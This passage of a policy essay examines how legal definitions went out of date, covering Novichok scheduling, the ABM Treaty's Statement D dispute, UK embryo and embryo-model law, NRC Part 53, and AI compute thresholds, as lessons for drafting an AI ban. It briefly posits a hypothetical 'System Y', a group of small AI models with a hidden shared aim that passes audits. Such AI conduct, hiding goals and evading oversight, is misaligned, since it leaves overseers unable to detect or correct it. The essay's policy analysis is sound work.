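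Reporting duties for Novichoks began only on 7 June 2020. Until then, a country that kept them as weapons was violating the convention, but one that studied them for defence did not have to report them. The same liquid can be used for defence research or for murder, and the general purpose criterion depends on intention, which outsiders can rarely see until someone uses the chemical. The lists give inspectors something to check before then.

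Countries also did not have to report work on Novichoks done before 7 June in their first annual report, or declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused Russia of the attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the Shikhany centre, where Soviet scientists had reportedly first developed Novichoks. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia would not have to declare the centre if it finished the demolition in time.

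The convention also had no deadline for laboratories that were already working with a chemical when it was added to the list, and so could not give notice 180 days before starting. OPCW officials set a deadline of 2 October 2020, and they let declared laboratories that had already changed their work continue while filing the paperwork. System X would create the same difficulty, because a rule about what developers must do before training begins does not help with an AI that has been learning for years. The officials resolved the problem because they could choose a reasonable date and nobody had to treat the missing deadline as a ban or as permission.

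### How the lists changed

Countries can change the schedules without amending the convention's articles. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates a proposal, and its Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If a country objects within 90 days, the decision passes to the annual conference of all members, so one objection can delay a change but can't block it. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members. No country has to ratify it (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019).

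In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The council recommended this in January 2019, and Russia, which denied any part in the Salisbury attack, objected in April. Russia's own proposal included much narrower versions of the same families and some carbamates that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. The council rejected it because members disagreed about one of its five parts. Russia dropped that part in September, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The new listings, the first change ever made to the schedules, took effect 27 months after the attack.

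In OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the Russian entry for the chemical family that reportedly includes the Salisbury agent covers only six molecules. The American, Canadian and Dutch entry covers the same core structure with side chains of up to ten carbon atoms, which by a rough count includes more than a hundred billion molecules.

The new lists were still too narrow. On 20 August 2020, ten weeks after they took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. OPCW (2020) found that the chemical resembled those in two of the new entries but was not on the list. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that April that related Novichoks were still missing. The list missed this poison even though everyone involved knew by then what kind to expect, while the general definition covered it without any change.

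An AI ban could use only part of this definition, which depends on what a chemical can do and what its holder wants it for. The draft treaties on superintelligence already use the first criterion, since they define superintelligence by what it could do. The second is less useful against harm that nobody intended. A clause about intended use would not cover System Y, because nobody who built it wanted the group of models to have its hidden aim.

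### Statement D

The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a few small defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Both governments hoped these limits would reduce the pressure to build more missiles. Missile defences then consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars, so most of the limits concerned these. For example, one limit on large radars capped the product of average power in watts and antenna area in square metres at three million. That formula would not apply to a laser that shot down missiles, or to an optical sensor that tracked them without sending out a signal.

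The negotiators foresaw this problem. Article II defines an ABM system by its function, "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and describes such systems as "currently" consisting of interceptors, launchers and radars. The delegations also initialled Agreed Statement D, published in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which covers future systems "based on other physical principles" with components "capable of substituting for" those three. If either country created such a system, specific limits on it "would be subject to discussion" and agreement between them.

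The negotiators could refer to lasers without knowing how they would work because they described future devices by the role they would fill. But Statement D does not specify what each country may do before the two agree. Article III settles this for deployment by forbidding every system it does not specifically permit, as the State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon in the letter that accompanied the treaty. The rules on testing are less clear, because Article V bans the development and testing of ABM systems based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers, but no clause states outright whether this includes the new technologies in Statement D.

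### The 1985 dispute

In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of systems using new physical concepts, and prohibited only their deployment. The next day Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, wrote in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1985) that the administration had until then told Congress and its allies the opposite.

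People at the time called McFarlane's interpretation "broad" and the older one "narrow", but *permissive* and *restrictive* are clearer here. The two readings differ mainly on one point.

| Activity | Restrictive reading | Permissive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a fixed laser on land at an agreed range | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a laser weapon in orbit | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying a laser defence | Banned until both countries agree on limits | Banned until both countries agree on limits |

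Supporters of the permissive reading argued that Statement D would otherwise be pointless. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a later paper with the same title as Nitze's memo, argues that if Article II already covered future systems, the rest of the treaty would apply to them without a separate statement. Supporters could also rely on the word "created", since Nitze reported that both governments accepted that creating a system could include developing and testing it.

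The Reagan administration's best evidence for its broad reading of the ABM Treaty was the negotiating record. According to Nitze, the American negotiators had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, but the Soviet side resisted and reluctantly accepted only a limit on deployment. The administration argued that if the Soviet Union had never agreed to a ban on testing, the United States had little reason to observe one.

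Supporters of the restrictive reading have a good answer to the first argument. Article V allows fixed systems on land, so a country could legally develop and test a land-based laser and then want to deploy it. Statement D covers that situation, so it is not pointless. The statement also opens with its aim, which is to ensure that both countries keep their promise not to deploy prohibited systems. It would be odd for a sentence meant to strengthen one ban to create an exception to another. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union agreed with the restrictive reading. According to an American participant's record of the talks in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet position was that Statement D "cannot authorize the creation of prohibited components", although Moscow would accept laboratory research.

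The restrictive reading seems stronger on the text alone, since it gives every clause a purpose, but it was not the only reasonable one. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the permissive reading in a 1987 study for Congress but called the language "ambiguous", according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

The United States did not interpret the treaty consistently. At the time, it was also accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Statement F, another of the agreed statements, allowed large radars for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet Union relied on that exception. Nitze pointed out that the American accusation depended on reading Statement F in light of the whole treaty's purpose. The permissive reading of Statement D instead focused on a single sentence.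 An administration that used both readings would be applying the treaty's purpose to restrain the Soviet Union and its literal wording to free the United States.

The dispute also began when a new reading of the treaty would help the programme. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* describes lawyers who "strained" to find a reading that would allow space-based defences. Reagan said the issue had come up as SDI progressed.

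### How the dispute ended

Nitze advised the administration to reassure Congress and its allies. The planned five-year, $26 billion programme fitted within the restrictive reading, so the United States would gain little by abandoning that reading. Later that month Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the administration considered the permissive reading legally correct but would continue to run SDI under the restrictive one.

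This affected the programme. In *Broad Interpretation*, a memo from about two years later, Nitze told Shultz that engineers had designed the next space experiment, Delta 181, to comply with the restrictive reading. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favoured the permissive reading, complained in *Weighing the Evidence* that the policy stopped engineers from testing space-based interceptors under real conditions.

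The restrictive reading was also imprecise. Officials could argue that a test device was not an ABM component because it was not "capable of substituting for" an interceptor or a radar. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the treaty gave "inadequate guidance" on how to read terms like this. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the restrictive reading.

The ABM Treaty's wording alone did not restrain the United States, whose government believed it allowed the tests. The government held back because Congress funded SDI and because it wanted its allies' continued support, which Nitze called "essential". An AI enforcing a ban might not need money or approval from anyone.

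Statement D's main weakness for drafters is that it required a discussion without making clear what was allowed in the meantime. The Chemical Weapons Convention settles this in advance by treating a new poison as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose. A clause for System Z could likewise state that builders may offer proof in place of an audit, and that the system stays banned until named officials accept the proof. This would avoid an argument like the one in 1985, but it would prolong the ban if the officials could not agree.

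### What the treaties reveal about endings

Both treaties have unlimited duration, and neither contains a condition for lifting its ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have a rule for when an old weapon is no longer dangerous enough to count as an ordinary one. Weapons made before 1925 qualify as "old" by date, and countries may destroy them as toxic waste once the OPCW confirms their age. Weapons made from 1925 to 1946 qualify only if they have deteriorated too much to be used. According to the OPCW, its members have yet to agree on guidelines for judging this. An advanced AI is far harder to understand than a decaying shell, so agreeing on a test for when it is safe would probably be harder too.

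A fixed date can also leave room for disagreement. During the later talks on SDI, American officials discussed a period in which neither country would deploy new defences. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, insisted that once the period ended the United States could deploy whatever it liked, without giving notice of withdrawal. According to the State Department's record, another participant said he understood it differently.

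The American negotiators came closest to writing an exit condition in May 1972, in a unilateral statement outside the treaty. They said that if the two countries did not agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years, this could justify withdrawal. There was no such agreement by 1977, but the United States stayed in the treaty until June 2002. The encyclopedia article *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* gives the reason for withdrawal as the risk of nuclear blackmail by a rogue state. The American government could ignore its own condition when the deadline passed and later leave for a reason it had not written down, whereas an AI enforcing the same condition would have lifted the limits in 1977.

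## Embryo research and nuclear licensing after the technology changed

National licensing laws work rather like unlock conditions. An activity stays illegal until officials find that it meets written requirements, which depend on defined terms. British law on human embryos and American rules on nuclear reactors both used terms that fitted the technology of their day but not what came later. As a result, a new embryo technique was left unregulated and new reactor designs became harder to license.

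### An embryo without fertilisation

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep human embryos outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", at a time when nobody knew another way to make one.

In *cell nuclear replacement*, scientists replace an egg's nucleus, which holds most of its genes, with the nucleus of another cell, such as a skin cell. The egg can then develop into an embryo without fertilisation. Researchers in Scotland used this method to clone Dolly the sheep, whose birth they announced in 1997.

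In January 2001 Parliament approved new regulations on the purposes of embryo research. Bruno Quintavalle challenged them in court for the ProLife Alliance, a political party that opposed embryo research. He argued that an embryo made by cell nuclear replacement was not an "embryo" under the Act, so the HFEA had no power to license anyone to make one. Alternatively, he argued, if the Act did cover these embryos, it banned the technique, because another clause forbade replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo.

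Mr Justice Crane accepted the main argument on 15 November 2001, ruling that a cloned cell could not meet the definition because fertilisation never took place, according to the case digest *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. BioNews, a news service on fertility and genetics, later reported that the party's win left cloning unregulated in Britain for the time being, both for research and for making babies.

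The government had thought that cloning babies was already banned because it relied on the HFEA to refuse every application, but the HFEA could refuse only applications for work it had the power to license. The Department of Health's explanatory notes to the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) give this gap as the reason for the Act. Ministers introduced the bill on 21 November, the House of Commons dealt with it in a single day, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman "a human embryo that has been created other than by fertilisation".

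That wording covers every method of making an embryo except one, including methods not yet invented. Hazel Blears, the minister who presented the bill, told the Commons that the bill dealt only with reproductive cloning (Hansard, *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*, 2001). The government put off any decision on research cloning until the courts had heard its appeal (Hansard, 2001).

### How the judges extended the definition

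The Court of Appeal reversed Crane's ruling on 18 January 2002, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously upheld that decision on 13 March 2003.

The Lords took their test from a dissent in a case about abortion. A 1967 Act allowed abortions "by" a doctor, at a time when all abortions were surgical. From 1971 hospitals began to use a drug instead, which nurses gave over 18 to 30 hours under a doctor's supervision. In 1981 the Lords ruled three to two that the nurses were acting legally. Lord Wilberforce, dissenting, said that an Act could be extended to something new if the new facts belonged to the "same genus of facts" as those Parliament had dealt with, or if the Act had a clear purpose that only the extension could fulfil. He added that judges must not ask what Parliament would have done if it had known about the new facts and then supply the answer themselves.

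In the Quintavalle case Lord Bingham held that cloned embryos passed both tests. According to the digest *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, he thought the drafters used "where fertilisation is complete" to fix the time from which the Act protects an embryo, not to limit which embryos it protects. Lord Steyn thought the court could either treat the phrase as a mere illustration or read in the words "if it is produced by fertilisation", and he preferred the first option.

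Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, objects that the Quintavalle decision rewrote the law. Kelly separates two questions that judges often confuse. The first is whether a word's meaning has changed. In 1997, for example, the Lords decided that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 now included psychiatric illness, because doctors had come to understand the mind as part of the body. The second is what to do about something the drafters never foresaw when the meaning of their words has stayed the same. Nobody in the Quintavalle case claimed that "fertilisation" had a new meaning, and a cloned embryo is not a fertilised one. Kelly uses the term *recasting* for treating a law as if it had different words.

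Kelly worries about recasting partly because only Parliament is supposed to change Acts, and partly because it can be unfair. Court decisions usually apply to the past as well as the future, so someone who relied on the plain words may learn afterwards that they were breaking the law. In BioNews' *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, an opponent of cloning also complained that the decision would cover every kind of embryo that scientists might ever devise.

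The judges still had strong reasons for the extension. Without it, anyone could have made cloned human embryos for any purpose short of pregnancy. Lord Steyn thought Parliament had plainly meant to protect all embryos, however they were made. This was close to what Fuller described as an easy case, because it is hard to think of a purpose of the 1990 Act that leaving out cloned embryos would have served.

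The "same genus" test is less reliable, because a new thing belongs to many groups at once, as Kitcher's tiger does, and the judge chooses which one to use.

The Lords then read the other disputed clause literally. The Act banned replacing the nucleus of a cell *of an embryo*, but cell nuclear replacement puts the nucleus into an egg, and no embryo exists until afterwards, so the ban didn't apply. By reading the definition according to its purpose and the ban literally, the court arrived at the position the government had assumed before the case began, that scientists could clone embryos for research with a licence. *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*, an article on teaching the case, suggests that a purposive reading of the ban might have led to the same result, since replacing an embryo's nucleus destroys an embryo while the Dolly technique creates one. But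 the article also finds this approach circular, because the judge has to get the purpose of the clause from the clause itself.

Anyone who can choose, clause by clause, whether to read a law literally or according to its purpose has a great deal of power over the result. In Britain, Parliament could have overruled the judges at any time. It later changed the definition, and since the 2008 amendments the Act has described an embryo just as "a live human embryo".

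### Models that may not be embryos

*Stem cell-based embryo models* soon complicated the shorter definition. Scientists can make these models by returning ordinary cells, such as skin cells, to a state in which they can become almost any tissue, then coaxing them to assemble into structures that resemble early embryos. They hope to use the models to learn why so many pregnancies fail, and they can make far more of them than the number of embryos couples donate.

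Jackson (2024), in *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, explains that the HFEA assumes embryo models are not embryos in law. She thinks a court would have to strain the Act to decide otherwise. In 2003 everyone agreed that a cloned embryo was an embryo in the ordinary sense of the word, whereas most scientists don't describe the models that way. On the HFEA's assumption, British researchers need no licence for the models and face no legal limit on how long they may grow them. The Act's rule against unsafe pregnancies forbids placing in a woman "an embryo other than a permitted embryo", so if a model isn't an embryo, placing one in a woman is apparently legal. Jackson adds that a doctor who did this would breach professional duties, and that scientists and clinicians agree nobody should do it.

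The drafters of the Act had prepared for something like this. Section 1(6) lets a minister expand the definition of "embryo" by regulation, without a new Act. No minister has used the power, and Jackson's account suggests why. The HFEA cannot apply lighter rules to some embryos than to others, so the minister can only leave the new entities without special regulation or put them under the full regime, which would stop all current work until the scientists had obtained licences. A similar power in an AI ban could have the same defect. Officials might be able to declare System Z a "trained model", but that would only require an audit of its weights, which could not be done because System Z has no weights.

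Some countries define an embryo by what it can become. Dutch law covers a cell or connected group of cells that "has the capacity to develop into a human being", and Australian law includes any process that starts organised development with the potential to reach a certain stage. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* finds it plausible that both definitions already cover some embryo models.

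In June 2020, researchers in Australia told the national licensing committee that they had made embryo-like structures from reprogrammed cells, and the committee immediately halted further experiments. It decided that the structures were embryos under Australian law and issued the first licence in October 2022, for up to 117,010 of the structures, according to *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells*. The law's broad definition of an embryo covered the new technology from the start, and the research stopped for more than two years.

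A definition by capacity is also hard to apply, because finding out whether an embryo model could become a person would require placing it in a womb, which Jackson calls unethical now and for the foreseeable future. The draft AI treaties' definition of superintelligence has the same problem. The Australian definition is easier to apply because it depends only on whether an entity could reach an early stage of development, which scientists can observe in a dish.

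### A limit of 14 days

The 1990 Act also forbids keeping an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the *primitive streak* if that comes sooner. The streak is a line of cells that shows where the body will form, and after it appears an embryo can no longer split into twins. The rule comes from the 1984 report of a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. She wanted a limit that was easy to check, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

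For decades the 14-day limit barely constrained scientists, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* reports that laboratories now destroy embryos on day 14 because the law requires it, not because they lack the technology to continue. In 2024 the HFEA recommended a limit of 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024). The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said that scientific possibility was a reason to ask whether the law should change, but not a sufficient reason to change it (Thompson, in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*). The change would need an Act of Parliament, and for now the limit remains 14 days.

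People may agree to a limit most easily while nobody is near it. But developers had already passed the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft AI treaties when the drafters proposed it.

The 14-day limit is outdated, or at least contested, as a number for embryos, but for embryo models the concept itself fails and no number would work. Models are not made by fertilisation, so there is no day zero to count from, and a model can jump to a stage that an embryo reaches at about day 17 without ever forming a primitive streak. Jackson quotes the philosopher Monika Piotrowska, who says that the rule "has come untethered from the features it was meant to protect".

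Some limit probably makes sense for embryo models too. Scientists have grown mouse models until they had the beginnings of a brain and a structure that beat like a heart. Jackson suggests combining several limits and stopping at whichever comes first. Scientists could stop after the shortest time their research needed, when some feature such as the first nerve tissue appeared, or at 28 days. One of these limits might not work for a new kind of model, but the rule would fail only if none of the three worked. An AI ban could use the same approach by ending only when several unrelated conditions were all met. However, a single obsolete condition could then keep the ban in force forever.

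### Guidelines that lasted four years

Most researchers in the field look to the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which have no legal force. In 2021 the society divided embryo models into two classes. Scientists needed specialist review to work with *integrated* models, which contained both the embryo's own cells and supporting tissues, such as those that form the placenta, and might develop further if grown for longer. They only had to report work with *non-integrated* models, which lacked some of these parts.

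The division assumed that a model without the supporting tissues would stay simple. By 2025 experiments had made this assumption hard to defend. Britain's voluntary code of practice on embryo models had already noted that some non-integrated models developed complex, advanced structures, according to BioNews' *Complexity without ethics*. An ISSCR working group reported that scientists could now make increasingly complex models efficiently "without reliance on major extraembryonic lineages", meaning the main supporting tissues (ISSCR). The ISSCR's glossary now lists "non-integrated" as a term that scientists used from 2021 to 2025.

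A similar mistake let System Y, the group of small models, pass its audits. The society found its mistake sooner because scientists publish what their models do.

The 2025 guidelines drop the division between the two classes of model. Every three-dimensional model should have a clear scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and a suitable form of oversight, and none may be placed in a womb (ISSCR). This replaces a rule with a standard, in Kaplow's sense, because the decision now depends on a committee's judgment rather than the model's category. *Complexity without ethics* describes the old division as clear and broadly accepted in the field. The society also banned growing models outside the body "to the point of potential viability", so researchers will again have to judge a capacity that nobody may test.

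### Reactors whose fuel is already liquid

The American reactor rules had the opposite fault, because they applied to designs they didn't fit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors under two sets of federal regulations, Part 50 and Part 52. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes both as largely tailored to big light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Nearly every commercial reactor in the United States has been of this kind.

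A light-water reactor uses solid fuel, pellets of uranium oxide inside long metal tubes cooled by water. If the water is lost, the tubes overheat and burst, and the fuel can melt. Engineers call this *core damage*, and American practice treats an estimated frequency of once in 10,000 years of operation as a benchmark for an acceptable plant. For decades, the U.S. rule on emergency cooling has limited the tubes to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

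Some newer reactor designs dissolve the uranium in molten salt, so there are no fuel pellets or tubes to damage, and the fuel is liquid whenever the reactor is running. If "core damage" means damage to pellets or tubes, it can never happen in such a reactor, and the design scores perfectly on the main measure of risk. But if it means melted fuel, the reactor counts as damaged whenever it runs. Some designs handle overheating by draining the fuel from the core into storage tanks, so an empty core is the safe state. The danger that the term stood for, radioactive material escaping into the surroundings, remains, but the escape would come from a leaking pipe or tank.

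Liquid fuel was already known when the rules took shape. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small molten-salt reactor from 1965 to 1969 for the Atomic Energy Commission, which was also the licensing authority. Officials wrote the rules for the reactors that companies were ordering and, as with the Novichoks, left out a case that some people had already seen.

### Exemptions

The NRC's rules let an applicant ask for an exemption from a particular requirement, which the NRC may grant if the exemption is lawful and safe and special circumstances apply. One such circumstance is that applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it. This lets the NRC interpret a rule by its purpose through a set procedure, in which the applicant has to name the requirement and argue the case, and officials have to answer in writing.

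Exemptions have worked well when a new technology differs only slightly from what a rule describes. The emergency cooling rule named two materials for fuel tubes, zircaloy and ZIRLO, both zirconium alloys. When manufacturers developed another zirconium alloy, M5, power companies needed exemptions to use it. The NRC granted them once it was satisfied that the same temperature limits would protect the new tubes.

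A molten-salt reactor has no tubes, and it would need exemptions from many requirements at once. Exemptions also only remove requirements. If the old rules don't cover leaking salt, the staff must devise conditions for each applicant, and the next applicant can't be sure of getting the same ones.

This kind of clause would suit System Z, whose builders could use their proof to apply for an exemption. It would do nothing for System Y, whose builders would have no reason to apply because the system has already passed the test.

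### Safety as a result to achieve

In January 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write new rules by the end of 2027. The rules had to be "technology-inclusive", applying to many kinds of reactor. They also had to be "risk-informed", with requirements based on how likely and how serious an accident is, and "performance-based", setting a required result and leaving the method to the applicant.

The result is a new set of regulations, Part 53. The NRC affirmed the final rule on 25 March 2026 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), and it took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026). Part 53 is optional. The older pathways remain open, and existing technologies may also use the new one (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). Designers of molten-salt and gas-cooled reactors should be able to use it without many exemptions, according to Nuclear Engineering International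 (2026).

The change is easiest to see in the treatment of a serious accident. The NRC's 2024 proposal limited the radiation dose to a person at the edge of the site to 25 rem over any two hours after the release begins, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. The older rules set the same limit but also require particular equipment. Under the performance-based approach, the designer identifies the functions that keep the dose below the limit, such as removing heat or containing the salt, and shows which parts of the plant perform them.

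A radiation dose means the same thing whatever the reactor is made of. In the terms of the formal work on translation, it is more like temperature than "weights". It is also close to the harm the rules are meant to prevent.

Even so, the new rule is limited to one category of technology, nuclear fission, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The NRC is dealing with fusion machines under separate rules.

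The main criticism of performance goals is that they are harder to verify. An inspector can check which alloy a tube is made of, but nobody can confirm by observation that a plant will have a serious accident less than once in 10,000 years. If a group of reactors has run for a total of N years without such an accident, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N per year. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 years would therefore take about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years. A hundred reactors of a new design would need three centuries to reach that total, and all commercial reactors in history have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years.

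The evidence has to come from calculation instead, and the applicant, who wants the licence, does most of it. Defenders of Part 53 can fairly reply that the old rules also rely on models, since nobody overheats a working power station to check that its fuel tubes stay below 2,200 °F. But engineers have spent half a century testing that kind of fuel, and a new design begins without such a record. AI builders have even less evidence to draw on when they must show that a system will never do something it has not yet had the chance to do.

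The NRC also presents Part 53 as a way to make licensing "faster, simpler, and more cost-effective" while keeping safety first, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less. The NRC issued the rule during what K&L Gates calls a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations under an order from President Trump. When officials restate a requirement in new terms and relax it in the same document, outsiders will find it hard to tell the two changes apart. An 18-month review that started on the day the rule took effect would end in October 2027, so it is too early to judge how strictly the NRC will apply the rule.

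### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Who decided | Time taken | Effect of the gap in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading of "embryo" | Judges | 9 weeks to the Court of Appeal, 16 months to the House of Lords | Research cloning unregulated until the first appeal |
| Emergency Act on cloning | Parliament | 19 days | Reproductive cloning not illegal |
| Australian licence for embryo models | Licensing committee | 28 months | Research halted |
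| New ISSCR guidelines | Scientific society | 4 years | Light oversight of some complex models |
| Part 53 | Congress, then the NRC | 7 years | New designs needed exemptions |

The times are counted from the High Court's ruling, the halt in Australia, the 2021 guidelines and the 2019 law. Starting from the 2019 law makes the NRC look faster than it was, because its rules had been a poor fit for liquid fuel for decades when Congress acted.

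The quickest repair closed a gap that frightened people, and the slowest opened a way for something the rules had obstructed. A plausible reason is that a government has to answer immediately for a gap that permits something alarming, whereas an obsolete prohibition harms a few developers and people who never learn what they missed. The 14-day limit fits this pattern, since the regulator itself asked for a longer one in 2024 and the old limit still applies. If an AI ban behaved similarly, its false locks would tend to outlast its false unlocks, at least where someone could still reverse a false unlock.

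Britain's gap on embryo models fits this pattern less well. It errs towards permission, yet Parliament has left it open for years. This is probably because no respectable clinic wants to start a pregnancy with a model, so nothing has forced Parliament to act. The emergency Act was also easier to write than Part 53. Nearly everyone in Parliament opposed cloning babies, and a single offence was enough, while Part 53 had to replace a body of engineering requirements.

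Only the judges repaired a rule without new text, so theirs is the only method here that an enforcing AI with fixed goals could use. It was fast but also the least predictable. Three levels of court read the same eight words, and the first came to the opposite conclusion from the other two. Crane's ruling in that first court, which may have been wrong, was the law for nine weeks, though Parliament dealt with its worst consequence within 19 days. If an enforcing AI made a similar mistake, someone would need to be able to step in as Parliament did.

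## How fast the terms of AI rules have gone out of date

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research stood for decades before any laboratory could reach it. Governments and companies began writing numerical limits and capability tests for advanced AI only in 2023, and have already replaced many of these terms. That short record gives a rough idea of how long the terms of an AI ban might last. Some of the replaced terms needed only a new number, while others relied on a concept that failed. A few still made sense, but whoever wrote them no longer wanted to be bound by them.

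### Training compute in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also directed the Secretary of Commerce to update these figures regularly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the figures had time to go out of date.

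California kept the higher figure in its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has been in force since January 2026. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the compute developers spend on later modifications. A state department must advise the legislature every year on whether the definition needs changing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. Both laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a badly placed threshold does less harm than in a ban.

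The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a lower figure and a more elaborate way of changing it. Developers have extra duties if their general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and regulators presume that it does once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold for these duties, but it must weigh criteria listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Act combines a general definition with something officials can count.

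The drafters expected the number to go out of date. They called it an "initial threshold" in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The full clause, reprinted by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the number when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The text on the Commission's site still gives the number as 10^25.

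It isn't clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the compute threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so older models stop qualifying as the leading ones improve. That is a reason to raise the threshold. But better algorithms let developers reach any given ability with less compute, so a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger would have to lower it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported in February 2025 that several flagship models had already crossed the threshold. That suggests it is too low for a law aimed at the few most advanced models, though it could still be too high for a ban aimed at dangerous ones. An AI instructed to keep a limit "up to date" would need to know which of these aims its makers had in mind.

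Officials have also had to decide which compute to count. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a general-purpose model is roughly one that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Developers who distill a model above that line must include the compute used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If a developer spends 10^22 FLOP distilling a model that took 5 × 10^24, the new model's total is 5.01 × 10^24.

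This change repaired a concept, since no lower number would have separated a distilled copy from an ordinary small model. It would also catch System Y, the group of 5,000 small models with a shared aim, if its builders had distilled them from a single large model, but not if they had trained each one from scratch. A model that learned mostly from web pages written by other AI systems would be a harder case.

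### What an unchanged limit allows

The earlier calculation for the invented clause showed how far a limit must fall to keep stopping the same models. Reversing it shows what an unchanged limit would allow. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a training run at the limit L can match one that would have needed L × rᵗ at the start. The table applies this to 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft superintelligence treaties.

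| Years without a change | Equivalent compute if the need falls 3 times a year | Equivalent compute if it falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

A legal run would match a 10^26 run of the starting year after a little over four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster one. EU negotiators agreed on their figure of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. By August 2025, when the duties attached to it took effect, a developer would have needed only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to do what had taken 10^25, assuming the threefold rate.

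The threefold estimate comes from years when anyone could work on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect models to keep improving under a cap on training, so their treaty would restrict that research, which should slow progress. They also expect some progress before the treaty takes effect, from better data as well as better algorithms. The drafters of a ban could schedule reductions in the limit in advance, but they would be guessing how fast it should fall.

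GPT-5 is evidence that compute limits have a worse problem than outdated numbers, because a more capable model can take less compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5, and it was clearly the more capable model. But the research institute Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had taken less compute to train, probably because OpenAI could gain more by putting extra reinforcement learning into a smaller model than by starting with a bigger one. A limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, and no limit could have done the reverse.

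Training compute has failed as a way to rank models near the frontier. It still works when the differences in compute are large, since nobody has made a leading model with a ten-thousandth of the usual compute. A ban with a limit far below the frontier can therefore rely on FLOP for longer than a law that tries to pick out the few most capable models.

The training count is a still weaker measure because it leaves out the computation done when the model is used. A rule could count that too, but the amount depends on how each customer uses the model, and use continues for years, so a regulator would have no natural total to measure.

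### A proposed replacement

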